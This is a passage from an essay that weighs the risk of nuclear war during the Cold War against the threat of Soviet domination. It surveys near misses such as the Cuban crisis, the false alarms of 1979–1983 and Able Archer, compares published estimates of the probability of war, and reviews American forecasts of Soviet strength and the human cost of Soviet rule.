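Kennedy was probably willing to make the trade openly if he had to. Sheldon Stern, a historian who has listened to the White House recordings, describes a fallback plan in History News Network's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* (2020). Under this plan, the United Nations would have proposed the trade as its own idea. Stern also reports that Kennedy told a young woman he was having an affair with that he would rather his children were red than dead. A year earlier, Kennedy had publicly attacked people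 who thought in those terms.

### False warnings, 1979–1983

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed an all-out Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the warning appeared at more than one command centre, so it did not look like a local fault. American forces went on alert, and the president's emergency command plane took off. Within minutes officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to a routine test on an overworked computer system.

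A faulty chip caused another alarm on 3 June 1980, when the computers showed as many as 2,200 missiles. The fault recurred three days later. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, notes that officers contained the second alarm at a lower level. Some bomber crews started their engines, but the command plane stayed where it was.

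In the best-known story from these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Jimmy Carter when he heard that the attack was not real. Kimball (2019) dates this to June 1980, but the National Security Archive's account mentions a computer test, which points to November 1979. Notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, published in 2020, leave some doubt about whether it happened. If it did not, the false warnings came less close to reaching the president than most histories suggest.

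The Soviet warning system failed on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. A new satellite network reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

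In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) writes that without Petrov and Arkhipov there might already have been a global nuclear war. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, senior officers would still have had to believe it, probably without confirmation from ground radar, and political leaders would have had to order a response to what appeared to be five missiles.

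### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise Western attack for more than two years, and some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on alert. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence chief, about a 9 November photograph that showed fully armed Soviet fighters at an East German base. He advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended on schedule.

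American officials disagreed about how serious this had been. In a May 1984 estimate, US intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board rejected this view and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Historians who have since worked in Eastern European archives mostly agree with the 1984 estimate. Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Warsaw Pact commanders knew such exercises well, recognised this one, and took precautions without expecting an attack. His evidence is stronger on what military staffs thought than on the private fears of Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, who was dying in hospital.

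### How close each incident came

A near miss is an incident that could have led to nuclear war if at least one more thing had gone wrong. Counting the further failures needed for war gives a rough way to compare near misses.

| Incident | Failures still needed for general war | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Planned invasion of Cuba | 3 | No settlement by about 29 October; Soviet officers use tactical weapons; the fighting spreads beyond Cuba |
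| U-2 shot down over Cuba | 4 | Kennedy retaliates and invades; then no truce, tactical use and escalation |
| B-59 | 3 | The crew fires the torpedo; Washington replies with nuclear weapons; the exchange spreads |
| Alarms of 1979 and 1980 | 3 | Officers fail to check the sensors; the president believes the warning; he orders a launch |
| Petrov's alarm | 3 | Petrov reports an attack; his superiors believe him; Soviet leaders order a launch |
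| Able Archer | 2 | Soviet leaders decide that an attack is imminent; they choose to strike first |

Counting the failures each incident needed to lead to nuclear war can mislead, because some failures are much less likely than others. Able Archer needed the fewest but was probably among the less dangerous incidents, since Soviet leaders would have had to misread a familiar exercise and then start a war they expected to be ruinous. An invasion of Cuba was the most dangerous possibility. It would have begun with a deliberate order that most of Kennedy's advisers already supported, and the outcome would then have depended on frightened officers in battle.

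### Luck or safeguards

Voorhees argues in a book on the crisis that its peaceful end was essentially inevitable, because Kennedy and Khrushchev each kept personal control of the main decisions, neither intended to fight, and both hurried to settle out of terror of nuclear war. In a review of the book, Stern agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war but doubts that either leader had that much control. Soviet diplomats in Washington sent coded messages by commercial telegram, which could take up to twelve hours, and at least one Soviet commander in Cuba moved nuclear warheads to his missile base without permission. Blanton adds in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be* that when another U-2 strayed over Siberia on 27 October, the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

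Stern finds it almost inconceivable that the crisis, repeated a hundred times, would end peacefully every time. He would be right even if only two or three of the hundred ended in war, so his view is compatible with thinking that Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the crisis well. Voorhees's claim that a peaceful ending was inevitable is much stronger. It requires that almost nobody further down the chain of command could have started a war by mistake, and the shooting down of the U-2 is evidence against that.

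Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, gives luck much of the credit for the outcome, and he has written elsewhere that the world survived because chance put Arkhipov on that submarine. But American forces drove two other submarines to the surface, and their captains did not fire either. This suggests, though only weakly, that Soviet officers were generally reluctant to use the torpedo. If each of the three captains had had a 20% chance of firing, there would still have been about an even chance that none of them did.

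Radchenko warns that historians have reasons to exaggerate the danger. Dramatic stories attract readers, and frightening accounts of the past seem to encourage caution. The people who ran the weapons had reason to play it down, and the submarine commanders kept quiet about B-59 for decades.

The false alarms in the American warning system are better documented than the crisis. A Senate report of October 1980 found that, over roughly the previous eighteen months, officers had conferred 3,703 times about unusual readings, evaluated 147 of them as possible threats, and called a higher-level threat conference four times. They never reached the next stage, which would have brought in the president. These figures can support either worry about fragility or trust in the safeguards, since four alarms became serious in a year and a half but each stage stopped more than 95% of the alarms that reached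 it.

All of those alarms came while the superpowers were at peace, when officers had good reason to suspect a computer error. Nobody knows how well the same checks would have worked on 27 October 1962, when officers could easily have believed that an attack was real.

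## How likely nuclear war was: the estimates

The near misses show that nuclear war could have happened, but anyone weighing war against Soviet domination also needs a rough idea of how probable it was. Researchers mostly give an annual probability, the chance that a war starts in a given year. If that chance is *p* every year, peace lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the roughly 45 years from 1946 to 1991, this gives:

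| Annual probability | Chance of war in 45 years | Chance of 45 years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 96% |
| 1% | 36% | 64% |
| 3% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 99% | 1% |

The risk varied from year to year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. An annual figure is therefore an average over long quiet periods and a few dangerous weeks.

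Estimates also differ in what they count. A Soviet submarine firing one nuclear torpedo would have been a use of nuclear weapons, but it might not have led to the general war that Russell and Hook argued about. Estimates for today usually include India, Pakistan and North Korea, so they don't apply directly to the Cold War.

### What Kennedy and his advisers thought

The best-known estimate is Kennedy's, who put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His aide Theodore Sorensen published the figure in 1965, as Kennedy's later account of how the odds had seemed to him at the time. McGeorge Bundy, who had attended the same meetings as Kennedy, wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been at most about one in a hundred. Treasury secretary Douglas Dillon recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange".

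Kennedy and Bundy seem to have really disagreed about the risk. The risk analyst Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, points out that Kennedy was talking about the Soviets going to war and did not specify nuclear war. Both estimates could be right if a war over Cuba had only about a 3% chance of turning nuclear. But Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear warheads, and Scouras thinks a conventional war would probably have escalated.

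Their disagreement greatly changes the estimate for the whole Cold War. Even if every other month was safe, a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in October 1962 is equivalent to about 0.9% a year for 45 years, while a one-in-a-hundred chance is equivalent to about 0.02%.

The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence for Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's. Peace was 99% likely on Bundy's figure and 50% to 67% likely on Kennedy's, so the outcome favours Bundy's by two to one at most. Both men knew a lot about what American leaders intended and much less about what was happening on Soviet submarines. Kennedy gave his estimate while the fright was still recent, and Bundy gave his after another 26 years without a nuclear war.

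### What the public expected

American pollsters began asking about another world war before the Second World War had ended. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, collected about 200 poll results from 1944 onwards. The pollsters had asked people whether they expected a world war within periods ranging from six months to a lifetime. More people expected a world war after the communist coup in Prague in 1948, the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the Berlin crisis of 1961. Mueller compared the answers with New York Times front pages and found that belligerent news raised expectations of war and conciliatory news lowered them.

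The share of people who expect a war can't be read as the probability of one, because some of them may be certain and others may think it only slightly more likely than not. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the Roper poll in the mid-1940s offered the alternative that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it", fewer people expected war within 25 or 30 years than had expected it within ten years when asked the usual question.

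Although polls are a good record of when Americans were most afraid of war, they are poor evidence of how much danger there was. In 1976, 43% of Americans who were asked about a "world war" expected the United States to fight in one within ten years, which did not happen. There are almost no figures for the Cuban missile crisis, because pollsters had almost stopped asking such questions by the autumn of 1962.

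### Multiplying the steps to war

Hellman argues that people can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened from how often its early stages occur. He uses the supersonic airliner Concorde as an example. Its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures pierced a fuel tank. Yet a count of crashes made it look like the safest airliner in the world until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire in its first fatal crash.

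In 2008 he applied the method to a war between the United States and Russia that grew out of a crisis like the Cuban one. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out his calculation, which multiplies four numbers:

- The rate of events that could set off such a crisis: 0.06 a year, or three in 50 years
- The chance that one of these events becomes a crisis: one in three
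- The chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon: 10% to 50%
- The chance that this use grows into full-scale war: 10% to 50%

Multiplying the first three numbers gives a 0.2% to 1% annual probability that somebody uses a nuclear weapon. Multiplying by the fourth gives 0.02% to 0.5% for full-scale war. Over 45 years, the probability is 9% to 36% for any use and 1% to 20% for full-scale war.

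The last two inputs are guesses, because no such crisis has gone that far, and the first two are not much firmer. The three events were the Cuban missile crisis, a threat by President Ronald Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and a NATO plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues point out that if history had gone slightly differently, there might have been one such event or five.

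By 2021 Hellman preferred a simpler argument. He put the risk of a major nuclear war at around 1% a year, meaning between a third of 1% and 3%. He thought 10% was too high because deterrence had already lasted 66 years, and 0.1% too low because it would mean the world could probably carry on as it was for about a thousand years. At the past rate, there would be about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and he expected at least one to end in nuclear war.

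His case against 10% is sound, but his case against 0.1% depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If each such crisis has a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, as Bundy's figure implies, the chance of a war from fifteen of them is only about 14%, and the annual probability from such crises is about 0.015%. Hellman's estimate of the danger is much closer to Kennedy's. He suggests a 25% chance that the submarine B-59 would have used its torpedo, partly because one of the two officers in the story wanted to. Witnesses contradict each other about what happened, and the views of two men are a very weak basis for a probability.

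*Time to nuclear Armageddon*, a comparison of published estimates, lists a higher figure of 1.4% a year from Carl Lundgren's 2013 study of past decades. At that rate, the chance of nuclear war over 45 years would be 47%.

### Modelling false alarms

Engineers use a fault tree to work out which combinations of failures would cause a disaster and how likely each combination is. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built one for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. In their model, an alarm normally has to pass through these stages:

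1. A sensor reports a possible attack, and officers confer about it.
2. A different kind of sensor seems to confirm the report, and officers call a higher-level conference.
3. Officers decide with high confidence that the attack is real and brief the national leader.
4. The leader orders a launch before the missiles are due to arrive.

The inputs for the early stages came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when officers held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year and either none or two second-stage ones. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Soviet and Russian systems behaved similarly. They put the most likely chance of a serious crisis starting in a given year at 2%, and assumed a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. During a crisis, a single alarm that officers could not explain in time might reach the leader.

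They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs from a range of values. The median annual probability was 0.9% and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis lowered the median to 0.3%.

The later stages are the main weakness of this model too. For a stage that had never failed, Barrett and colleagues assumed that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before they counted any cases. After *n* cases without a failure, this gives an average chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next case fails. They knew of only one false alarm that had led a national leader to consider launching at once, which happened in 1995 when a Norwegian research rocket set off Russian warnings. With one case, the formula gives a one-in-three chance that a leader launches the next time this happens. This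 seems far too high in peacetime, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are better at producing a range than a best estimate. On the other hand, they left out many ways the systems could fail.

Their median is close to Hellman's 1%, even though it covers only false alarms and his figure covers every route to a major war. If both were right, almost all of the danger would come from false alarms and very little from leaders deliberately escalating a crisis.

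Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route to nuclear war, describing 14 and listing 60 historical incidents. They divided the routes into those where a government knowingly strikes first and those where it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. A crisis makes both kinds more likely because it brings more provocations and makes leaders more willing to believe an alarm. A model that treats alarms and crises as independent can therefore badly understate the danger.

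They declined to calculate the total risk because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Without knowing that, the number of incidents shows little about the risk. If each of 60 incidents had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so was 45%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the overall chance was 6%.

### Asking experts and forecasters

In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security specialists how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world within ten years. Their median answer was 20%. Scouras notes that the answers ranged from 0 to 100%, so most of the specialists must have been badly wrong. Most also thought terrorists were more likely than states to carry out an attack, which makes the survey a poor guide to the likelihood of war between states.

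Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. They put the question to 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, and also surveyed 401 members of the American public.

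| Group | Median by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | about 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | about 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | about 0.5% |

The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on two surveys, but 50 of the 151 gave at least one set of answers that contradicted each other, and Williams and colleagues discarded those answers. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on questions whose answers were soon known, and nobody has a comparable record on disasters that might happen once in several centuries.

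The same report summarises earlier surveys. In 1997 a group of eleven nuclear experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, or about 0.7% a year. A group of 23 non-experts gave nearly the same figure, 30%. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked about a much worse event, nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Twelve experts gave a median of 8%, or about 0.1% a year, and 88 superforecasters gave a median of 4%, or about 0.05% a year.

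All of these people were forecasting the world after the Cold War. Tegmark thinks the risk certainly fell after 1990 and may have risen again since. If the superforecasters are right about today and the Cold War was ten times as dangerous, the annual probability of nuclear war then was about 0.5%, or 20% over 45 years. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and nobody has measured it.

### What 45 years of peace can show

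The years without nuclear war rule out very high estimates, such as C. P. Snow's claim that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war are enough to reject, with 95% confidence, an annual probability above 8%. For 45 years, the limit is about 6.4%.

Below that limit the record is much less informative. Forty-five years of peace favour an annual probability of 0.1% over 3% by almost four to one, but over 1% by only about three to two. Only one side had the bomb in the first few of those years, so the record of mutual deterrence is shorter.

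The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of trials so far. Barrett and colleagues used the same formula for the untested stages of their model. After 45 years without a nuclear war, it gives 1/47, or about a 2% chance of one in the next year.

Laplace's rule starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In 1946 this would have meant a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. It would also have meant only a 1% chance that the true annual probability was below 1%, where many of the estimates above lie. Other starting assumptions give quite different answers:

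| Starting assumption about the annual probability | Chance of war in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 45 years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | 50% | 2.1% |
| 0.1%, 1% or 10%, all equally likely | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, all equally likely | 2.8% | 0.3% |

Adding 0.01% to the list cuts the estimate by more than a third, even though 45 years of peace would be almost as likely at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 0.01%. Laplace's 2% therefore comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption.

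### The selection effect

These calculations don't account for a selection effect, the bias that arises because only survivors can look back on the Cold War. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, every later historian would find an unbroken peace, however dangerous the period had been. The peaceful record would then be no evidence about the risk of such a war. Baum and colleagues conclude that allowing for this bias should raise estimates based on the historical record.

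The fewer people a war would leave alive, the larger the correction. One way to calculate it is to treat oneself as a randomly chosen person living after 1991. With no selection effect, 45 years without nuclear war favour an annual probability of 0.1% over one of 3% by 3.8 to 1. If a war would halve the number of people alive, the ratio falls to 2.4 to 1. If only 1% would be left, the ratio is almost even. Xia and colleagues calculate that more than a billion people would still have food during the famine after a nuclear war, so the correction is probably moderate.

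Some philosophers reject the correction altogether. They often use an example that John Leslie made famous, in which a prisoner is still alive after all fifty marksmen in a firing squad have fired. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival would otherwise be extremely unlikely. By the same reasoning, people alive in 1991 could treat their survival as evidence that the risk had been fairly low. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, which would matter much more for a danger that left nobody alive.

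The selection effect also cannot explain why there were no smaller nuclear attacks during the Cold War. If a submarine had sunk an aircraft carrier with a nuclear torpedo, or one bomb had destroyed one city, nearly everyone would have survived. A full-scale war could well have begun with such an attack. Survivors can also count near misses, and there should have been many if the world was very dangerous and avoided war by luck.

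### The case that the danger was exaggerated

In a 1988 article and later books, Mueller argued that another world war had never been very likely, with or without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had both come out of the Second World War with most of what they wanted, and both remembered how destructive it had been. Soviet doctrine emphasized revolutions in other countries and did not call for a direct attack on the West. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz also thought the risk was close to zero, but he credited deterrence.

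Gavin adds that predictions about nuclear weapons have a poor record. He writes that by 1947 people considered a third world war with nuclear weapons "all but inevitable". He also doubts that a devastated Soviet Union and a United States with no interest in taking territory would have been bound to fight, even without the bomb.

The sceptics are right that leaders' reluctance should lower the estimates. A leader who dreads war is less likely to start one deliberately and less likely to believe an alarm. If a leader would launch on one convincing false alarm in a hundred rather than one in three, the estimated risk from such alarms should fall by a factor of about thirty.

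But the argument is stronger for presidents and general secretaries than for their subordinates, such as the officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba against Khrushchev's orders. Gavin himself concedes that declassified documents show Cold War crises were "far more unstable and dangerous than we had thought".

If Mueller was right, people had probably exaggerated the danger of Soviet conquest as well as the danger of nuclear war, because a Soviet leadership that was content with its gains and afraid of a major war was unlikely to conquer Western Europe. The sceptics' case is therefore a weaker argument for a firm deterrent than it first appears, since it implies that the deterrent was less necessary as well as safer to keep.

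### A defensible range

The estimates cover different events and periods, so their differences are partly a matter of definition.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman's 2008 model, from Baum and colleagues | Full-scale US–Russian war after a Cuban-type crisis | Based mainly on the Cold War | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war by any route | Since 1955, and today | about 1% |
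| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | Since about 1975 | 0.9% (median) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths, any countries | To 2045 | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | To 2045 | about 0.05% |

A defensible estimate of the chance of full-scale war between the superpowers during the Cold War is an average of 0.1% to 2% a year, or 4% to 60% over 45 years. An estimate below 0.1% requires a figure close to Bundy's for the Cuban crisis and the belief that Berlin, the false alarms and everything else added very little. Estimates much above 2% assume that the probabilities of the untested steps were near the top of their ranges, and imply that the world was fairly lucky. The use of at least one nuclear weapon was more likely than full-scale war. It was two to ten times as likely if, as Hellman assumed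 in 2008, such use would have led to full-scale war 10% to 50% of the time.

This range is wide enough to support opposite policies. Suppose that keeping the deterrent cut the risk of Soviet domination by 38 percentage points, as in the earlier invented example, and that disarming would have removed all risk of war. The break-even ratio would be about 9 at the lower end of the range and about 0.6 at the upper end. In practice, disarming would have left some risk of war, so the ratio would have been higher at both ends.

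Several estimates are close to 1%, but they are not independent. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and both relied on the same few incidents. Scouras has also noticed that people who guess at nuclear risks tend to choose either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition about these risks is not very precise.

Better archives could narrow the range of estimates, for instance by showing how many serious alarms the Soviet system produced, but probably not by much. The estimates depend mainly on what leaders and officers would have done once they believed an attack was coming, or once the first weapon had exploded, and no government with a nuclear-armed enemy has ever faced the second situation.

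## What became of the Soviet threat

The break-even ratio depends as much on the chance of Soviet domination as on the chance of war, and people in the 1950s could only guess at both. By 1991, events had tested many of their guesses about Soviet power. Events had also shown what it was like to live under Soviet rule for decades, but not how long that rule would have lasted if it had covered the world.

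### Forecasts of Soviet strength

Some American forecasts were precise enough to check.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Drafters of NSC 68 | 200 Soviet atomic bombs by mid-1954, and perhaps a surprise attack | About 150 bombs, and no attack |
| 1951 | Stuart Symington, a senior mobilisation official | Soviet "complete command of the world situation" by 1953 | Stalin died and the Korean War ended |
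| 1957 | US Air Force | 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1960 | Two by the end of 1960 |
| 1961 | The economist Paul Samuelson | A Soviet economy larger than the American one between 1984 and 1997 | About 55% as large in the early 1980s |
| 1978 | US intelligence agencies | By 1988 a Soviet first strike could leave as few as 17 of 1,000 American missile silos | Roughly a quarter would have survived even in 1991 |

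The forecast of the size of the Soviet stockpile was the most accurate, but it was a poor guide to what Moscow would do. According to the National Security Council's *Excerpts from NSC-68*, the drafters treated 200 bombs as the critical number because they assumed about half would reach their targets. They feared two large arsenals might be "an incitement to war" rather than a deterrent. By October 1953 Eisenhower's government had dropped the idea of a year of greatest danger. Holloway points out in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin had adopted a similar idea in the early 1950s and that his successors dropped it too.

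Symington wrote to Truman in January 1951, soon after China entered the Korean War. In *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Ojserkis describes that period as perhaps the greatest American panic of the Cold War.

In 1960 the Army and Navy forecast about 50 Soviet missiles by the middle of 1961, the Air Force about 200 and the CIA something in between. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, note that all of these figures were too high, and that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably by 1959. Until January 1960 the published American estimates described what Soviet factories could produce, not what they probably would. Khrushchev encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son that the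 number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and may well have believed in it.

The economic forecasts took longer to prove wrong. In 1959 the CIA director, Allen Dulles, told Congress that Soviet industry might go on growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, and the Soviet Communist Party's 1961 programme promised to overtake American output per head by about 1970. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) recounts that Samuelson's textbook put the Soviet economy at about half the size of the American one and gave 1984 and 1997 as possible dates for it to catch up. Catching up by 1984 would have required the Soviet economy to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster than the American one, and catching up by 1997 about 2 points faster. By the CIA's figures, it rose only from 48% of American output in 1961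 to 51% in 1969, a difference in growth of about 0.8 points a year, and at that pace it would have caught up in the 2050s. By 1980 Samuelson had moved his dates to between 2002 and 2012.

Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that other textbooks also described faster Soviet growth while reporting the same ratio between the Soviet and American economies for two decades. Government analysts did better. The CIA reported in January 1964 that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in each of the previous two years, partly because of bad harvests, and specialists soon took the longer slowdown for granted. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later accused the agency of portraying the Soviet economy as three times its real size. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, thinks the estimates were probably too high, but by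 much less than that.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA invited a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess its evidence on Soviet strategy. Team B argued that the agency had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and that the Soviets were building forces to fight and win one. People who shared this view warned that a "window of vulnerability" would open in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all American land-based missiles in their silos.

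Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked US estimates of Soviet missile accuracy against the papers of a Soviet defence official. US analysts had estimated that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, estimated that distance at 350 to 400 metres.

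The difference was important because it affected how many American silos would survive a Soviet attack. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres. With an accuracy of *A* metres, it has a 1 − 0.5^((300/*A*)²) chance of doing so. Even if every missile worked, two Soviet warheads fired at each of 1,000 silos would leave about 140 silos intact at an accuracy of 250 metres and about 460 at 400 metres. The United States could also retaliate with submarines and bombers.

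Podvig found that the main aim of the Soviet programme was to have missiles that could survive an American attack. Designers worked hard on mobile launchers and electronics that could withstand radiation, but they abandoned work on a guided warhead that would have made a first strike more practical. He attributed much of the build-up to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry, though he did not call the build-up benign.

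Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an opponent thinks as you do. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* found some of Team B's criticisms valid, but complained that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. Team B was right to question mirror-imaging, but the Soviet documents do not support its own view of Soviet thinking.

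These errors weaken every closing-window argument, because the rival was gaining more slowly than the forecasters thought, or not at all. They also strengthen the case Osgood and others made for small unilateral steps, since the United States could have safely taken more of them than it knew. They support full disarmament much less. Soviet leaders got a great deal of military power out of a modest economy, and Harrison (2017), in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991*, regards that economy as a success by that standard. On one index of national power he uses, the Soviet Union overtook the United States around 1970. The index favours a country organised for war because it counts things like steel and soldiers, but a disarmed Western Europe would have had good reason to worry about Soviet steel and soldiers.

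### What Soviet rule cost

Soviet officials hid famines and mass killings for decades, so neither Russell nor Hook had reliable figures for them. Since 1991 historians have been able to use the secret police's records, which show that the state shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Roughly 18 million people passed through the labour camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953. The authorities recorded about 1.6 million deaths there, an undercount because camps often released prisoners who were about to die. The state exiled about six million more to remote settlements. The famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people, with the highest death rates in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. A cautious total for Stalin's rule is ten million deaths, and some historians estimate close to twenty million. The total depends mainly on how they count the famines.

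Ten million was about 6% of the Soviet population at the time. Killing the same share of the world's three billion people in 1960 would have meant about 180 million deaths, more than in some of the nuclear wars that Kahn and the planners considered. This comparison, though not a forecast, shows that Hook was right to treat a world under someone like Stalin as a catastrophe in its own right, and that "better red than dead" assumed too easily that people would survive under Communist rule.

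Soviet rule killed far fewer people after Stalin. Within weeks of his death, his successors announced an amnesty that released more than a million prisoners. In 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress, and when his colleagues removed him in 1964 they gave him a pension. From 1956 to 1987 Soviet courts convicted about 8,000 people of anti-Soviet agitation or slander. That figure excludes people whom the authorities dismissed, watched or locked in psychiatric hospitals, but the repression was still on a far smaller scale than under Stalin.

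The new leaders still used force to control other countries. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the revolution of 1956 and some 200,000 fled. Hungarian courts later had more than 200 people executed. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 killed over a hundred civilians, and the purge that followed removed hundreds of thousands of people from the Communist Party and forced many of them into menial work. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, then claimed the right to intervene wherever a socialist government strayed too far, a policy that became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine.

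In the 1970s, most Soviet citizens were more likely to have to queue for goods than to be executed. Harrison describes an economy in which managers answered to the state rather than to buyers, so shops were always short of something. Incomes were fairly equal, but people with connections got goods without waiting, while others might wait indefinitely. The KGB, the secret police, screened office workers for loyalty, and many people hid their real beliefs and family histories from one another.

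There were large gains too. Almost all women could read by 1959, up from about one in five in 1897. A Russian boy's life expectancy at birth doubled over the same period, to more than 60. But a 40-year-old Russian man in 1989 could expect to live no longer than a man of the same age a century earlier.

This helps Russell, because by 1958 the alternative to nuclear war was rule by a government that had already stopped killing on Stalin's scale. Hook could answer that the Soviet leaders had stopped without being forced to, and that nobody could have prevented them from starting again. Communist rule outside Moscow's control also caused mass death after 1953. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward of 1958 killed perhaps 30 million Chinese.

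### Countries on the edge of Soviet power

Finland came closest to living under Soviet influence without Soviet rule. It had fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, lost about a tenth of its territory and paid heavy reparations. In a 1948 treaty, it promised to resist any German attack on the Soviet Union through Finland. It kept free elections, independent courts and private business. In return, politicians and editors avoided offending Moscow, and Soviet displeasure helped bring down a government in 1958. In 1973, parliament extended President Urho Kekkonen's term without an election, partly because Moscow trusted him.

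If Finland's position counted as domination, then domination could be quite mild. But a West that had surrendered could not have counted on the same treatment. Finland had shown in two wars that an occupier would suffer heavy losses, and Stalin had reason to fear that if he took it, neutral Sweden would join the Western alliance.

The Soviet Union was sometimes willing to leave territory it had occupied, as it did in Austria. Its troops held the eastern part of the country for ten years, then withdrew in 1955 under a treaty with the Western powers, and Austria declared itself neutral. This supports the case that Russell and others made for negotiating neutral zones in Europe. But the West withdrew its own troops from Austria in exchange, and each side kept the country out of the other's alliance.

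Yugoslavia and China both broke with Moscow but remained communist. Stalin expelled Yugoslavia from the bloc in 1948, expecting its leader, Josip Broz Tito, to fall, but Tito stayed in power with American aid. China's quarrel with Moscow was far more serious. In 1960 Khrushchev withdrew more than a thousand Soviet specialists from China, and after the border fighting of 1969 the Soviet Union kept a large part of its army facing China.

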